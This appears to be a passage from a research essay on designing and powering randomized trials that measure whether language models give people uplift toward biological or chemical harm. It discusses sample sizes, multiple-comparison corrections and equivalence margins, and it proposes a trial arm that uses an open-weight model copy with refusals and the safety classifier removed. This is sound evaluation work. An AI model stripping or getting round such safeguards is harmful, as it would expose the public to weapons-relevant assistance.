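RAND's 2023 exercise had a p-value of 0.64. If that came from an ordinary t-test, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using a model ran from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better on the nine-point scale. A gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan's score by almost a quarter.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thinks this may be an overstatement because the exercise tested only planning. The wide interval is another reason to think so. Walsh also notes that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants. In RAND's case, however, the teams with models scored lower, so a significant difference would have been evidence that models made plans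 worse.

The Los Alamos pilot had five people in each arm, so each person accounted for 20 percentage points. Only a gap of at least four people between the arms could have reached significance in a two-sided test. The counts also depended on which outcome was used. In the participant-by-participant results in the paper by Romero-Severson and colleagues, four people with o1 and three without it finished within two attempts. The control figure matches the total they report. The final chemical test confirmed the product for only three of the four with o1 and two of the three without it.

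These trials were small even for the field, but a typical trial can also reliably detect only large effects. Paskov and colleagues found a median size of 110 participants. With that many people split equally between two arms, a study of a task as hard as the core sequence has 80% power only if models raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 25%. Their list of challenges leaves out statistical estimation because the problems practitioners raised were about defining, identifying and generalising effects.

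### The dispute over OpenAI's threshold

A study that tests many outcomes will probably find something by chance. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 used five measures and five stages of work. If a study ran 25 independent tests at the 5% level and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

The Bonferroni correction guards against false positives from running many tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 25 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.002 instead of 0.05. OpenAI made a correction of this kind and concluded that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive".

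Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued that the correction was inappropriate because the study was designed to answer a single question set in advance, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He said a simple t-test on all the accuracy scores together would have been significant, as a footnote in OpenAI's write-up implied. Walsh likewise reports that the results would have been significant without the correction.

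Marcus has the stronger argument about priorities. The correction makes a study less likely to report an uplift that doesn't exist but more likely to miss a real one, and with a dangerous capability, missing a real effect is usually the worse mistake. However, a test that seems the obvious choice after the results are out is less convincing than one the researchers named beforehand. Pooling all the scores also mixes experts and students who used different versions of GPT-4. The estimated gains are the same whichever significance threshold is used.

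Hong and colleagues, by contrast, did not correct for multiple comparisons across their secondary outcomes, because they considered each task a separate skill. Their one significant task result was for cell culture among regular attenders (p = 0.025). It would not have been significant after a correction for four tasks, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

In the Amazon and Nemesys study, Gupta and colleagues divided 527 participants among four kinds of weapon and three groups, which left between 35 and 49 people in each combination. A gain had to pass significance tests for both new and revised plans, and a Bonferroni correction made each test harder to pass. If each test had 80% power and the two were independent, a real effect would pass both only 64% of the time. The study found no material uplift for chemical, biological or nuclear plans, but that doesn't show that the true gain was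 below the study's minimum of a tenth of the range.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name one primary outcome and the smallest effect of practical importance before the trial, which would settle most such disputes in advance. It also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 for any new claim about what AI causes, because early false positives set bad precedents. This stricter threshold is sensible for claims of uplift, but it also makes it easier for a developer hoping to find no uplift to get that result. Keeping the same power at 0.005 takes about 70% more participants than at 0.05. The guidelines warn that a nonsignificant result doesn't imply no effect. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

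### How many people it would take

The usual formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from 80% power. Squaring their sum gives about 7.85. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual results vary by chance. Because the difference between the rates is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times the sample.

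Take the control rate in Hong and colleagues' trial, 5 out of 76 or 6.6%. An odds ratio of 2 raises this to 12.3%, and the formula gives

7.85 × (0.0615 + 0.1082) / 0.0577² ≈ 400 people per arm

To study open weights, researchers would have to compare the API product with a copy whose safeguards have been removed. Suppose 12.3% of participants succeed with the API product, and removing the safeguards multiplies the odds of success by a further 1.5. The success rate with the altered copy would then be 17.4%, and the trial would need about 760 people per arm to detect the difference.

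| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| What Hong and colleagues planned for | 18.8% and 40.4% | 66 |
| What forecasters expected | 12% and 27% | 105 |
| Search and an API model, odds ratio 2 | 6.6% and 12.3% | 400 |
| API model and altered copy, odds ratio 1.5 | 12.3% and 17.4% | 760 |
| Odds ratio 2 on an easier task | 50% and 66.7% | 135 |

Refusals increase the sample size a trial needs. If they shrink an effect to 60% of its size, as in the earlier dilution example, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8. In the comparison of search with an API model, the increase is slightly smaller, from 400 to about 1,000 per arm, because outcomes also vary less when success rates are lower. A trial of a model that often refuses can therefore miss uplift both because refusals remove some of the effect and because the sample may be too small to detect the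 rest.

Control participants who secretly use AI have a similar effect because they raise the control arm's success rate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants in these trials can use commercial chatbots after hours, whereas people in a drug trial can't get an unapproved pill on their own. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 controls admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

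Testing who benefits most requires an even larger sample. *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that detecting an interaction, such as whether removing refusals helps experts more than novices, takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect. For an effect as large as the difference between the API model and the altered copy, that would be around 3,000 people per arm, which is more than any laboratory study is likely to recruit.

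### Getting more from each participant

Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by recording how far each one got. Hong and colleagues did this and found that a larger share of the model arm than of the control arm got through 21 of the 22 steps. The same people take all the steps, and anyone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so the steps can't be treated as independent coin tosses, which would produce a result that lopsided about five times in a million. An analysis of each person's furthest step, which avoids this problem, gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that models helped, depending on the task. That is useful evidence that models help people progress through a task, but people with models were slightly less likely to finish DNA assembly, even though more of them got through its earlier steps.

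According to Walsh, under OpenAI's scoring, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if they were correct, and so scored about the same as someone who had found nothing. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing the one before, so that everybody contributes data on every segment. In Hong and colleagues' trial, by contrast, only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. If models helped weaker participants reach that stage, the two groups attempting it would no longer be comparable.

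A trial that scores participants' progress can also need fewer people than one that records only whether they pass. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) when there is no better estimate. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per arm, and detecting one of 0.4 takes about 100.

An easier task produces more successes, so a trial needs fewer people. If half the control arm succeeds, detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about 135 people per arm instead of 400. But an easy task may not resemble the difficult work that policymakers worry about, and if nearly everyone passes without a model, the model can't improve the success rate much. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore prefer a task that almost nobody in the control arm can do. This works well when the model makes a large difference.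 For example, about 75 people per arm are enough if 1% succeed without the model and 12% succeed with it. It works badly when almost nobody in either arm succeeds, as mostly happened with the core sequence. A larger pilot, which Hong and colleagues also recommend, is the safest course because it lets researchers estimate the control arm's success rate before they fix the sample size.

In a crossover design, each person works both with and without the model, so differences in ability largely cancel out. For the same power, a crossover trial needs only (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a two-arm trial, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. If the correlation is 0.5, it needs a quarter as many. Zhang and colleagues used this design for most of their question sets. It suits laboratory work less well, because a person who learns to grow cells with a model's help keeps that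 skill when working without it.

The order of the two conditions also has to vary. In the Amazon and Nemesys study, the crossover group always had the model second, and no group revised a plan without it. Some of the improvement in revised plans could therefore have come from having a second day.

AI models could also stand in for participants. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using agents in pilot studies, where they could cheaply expose a badly designed task or an unintended shortcut. Paskov and colleagues see such agents as a complement to human participants, not a substitute. Simulating ten thousand novices would make the confidence interval very narrow, but it would be centered on the wrong value if simulated novices behaved differently from real ones. They probably would, since models alone outscored novices using models on several of Zhang and colleagues' tests.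 An agent also can't show whether a person's hands will be steady enough.

### Setting a margin beforehand

A nonsignificant result is not by itself evidence of safety. To test whether uplift is negligible, researchers can agree with decision-makers before the trial on an equivalence margin, the largest uplift they will accept as negligible. The model passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift is below this margin. A small trial makes it harder for the model to pass because its confidence interval is wider.

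If the true uplift is zero and 6.6% of people succeed in both arms, the sample needed for an 80% chance of passing is

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 / margin²

The calculation uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only the upper limit matters. A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 76 people per arm, 5 points about 300, and 2 points about 1,900.

By this standard, the laboratory trial ruled out an uplift of 10 points but not one of 5, since its interval reached about 7. A 10-point uplift would mean that people with the model succeed two and a half times as often, and few biosecurity officials would call that small. The margin for a negligible uplift has to come from a judgement about how many people might try and how much harm a success would do, not from statistics. Researchers also have to publish the margin before the results, or a developer could choose one that its model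 passes.

### Description or a bound

After running their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather have a detailed record of which mistakes people made in each segment and how they dealt with the model's errors. Such a record can suggest safeguards, such as having a model decline to give instructions for particular equipment. They also think regulators don't currently need a single go/no-go answer.

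They still want large samples. Their rule of thumb is that the treatment group should be about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, which they consider enough to detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, there is only a 63% chance of seeing even one such success, and raising that to 95% would require about 300.

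The case for description is strong, within limits. Observers can learn why a model failed to help, which a success rate doesn't show, and this is useful for applying the result to a different model. Variation between people is a weaker reason to give up on inference, because random assignment is designed to deal with it. Greater variation requires a larger trial or leaves a wider interval around the estimate.

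The claim about go/no-go decisions fits API products better than open weights. METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year alongside faster benchmark tests, and explains that this works only if a release is at least partly reversible. If a trial finds that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can add them. With open weights, the decision to publish is a single yes or no, and whoever makes it needs an upper limit on the likely harm. They can get that limit from an interval estimate, even an uncomfortably wide one, but not from a description of how people used the model. The same trial can produce both.

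### A three-arm trial

A trial aimed at open weights could randomly assign novices to three arms:

- Search: the internet without AI.
- Guarded: the internet and an open-weight model with its refusal training intact and a safety classifier in front of it, as in an API product.
- Altered: the internet and a copy of the same model without refusals or a classifier.

The researchers would run the guarded and altered versions of the model on their own servers, with the same interface, tools and speed. Any difference in results between those two arms would then come from the safeguards, and the difference between the search and altered arms would be the uplift from an unrestricted copy. The trial wouldn't measure what better scaffolding or fine-tuning for skill could add.

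Harmless tasks may not trigger the safeguards, in which case participants in the two model arms would get nearly the same help. The researchers should count refusals in the pilot. If there are too few, they could build a stand-in filter that blocks harmless questions about as often as the real safeguards block their dangerous counterparts. This would work only if the blocked questions matter about as much to the task as the dangerous ones would to an attacker.

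A trial would need 760 people per arm, or 2,280 in all, to detect the difference in full completion from the earlier calculation. That is about 15 times as many as in the largest laboratory trial so far. With 200 per arm, a trial whose primary outcome was a progress score across separate segments would have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between any two arms. On a segment that half the controls pass, it could detect a gain of about 14 percentage points. If the altered copy truly gave no uplift in full completion, the trial would have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of about 6 percentage points over search.

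The researchers could limit false positives without a Bonferroni correction by fixing the order of the tests. They would first test the altered copy against search, then against the guarded version only if the first result is significant. Either way, they should report the intervals for both comparisons and the equivalence margin they set beforehand. The people judging outcomes shouldn't know who had which version.

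METR puts the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million. If costs grew in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 600 people would cost about $7.5 million and one with 2,280 about $28 million. The true figures should be lower, because METR says most of the costs are fixed. It also says that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited, but dividing the same people among more arms would lower the power of each comparison. In METR's experience, skilled staff are harder to find than money. METR suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting and gives new participants each new model as it comes out. This would suit open-weight releases better than a fresh study every time, because a recent estimate would already exist when a developer was ready to publish the weights.

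Ethical concerns limit the design more than cost does. The tasks have to be harmless separately and in combination. Hong and colleagues chose materials that don't combine into anything dangerous, and an outside board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing beforehand. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that no likely mistake should create a hazard, and that someone should watch participants at all times. The altered copy would answer dangerous questions as readily as harmless ones, so the researchers should keep it on their own servers, log every request, and write a rule in advance for removing anyone who strays from the task. Even so, the trial would teach several hundred people laboratory skills that could be misused, so an ethics board could reasonably ask for the smallest sample that would answer the question.
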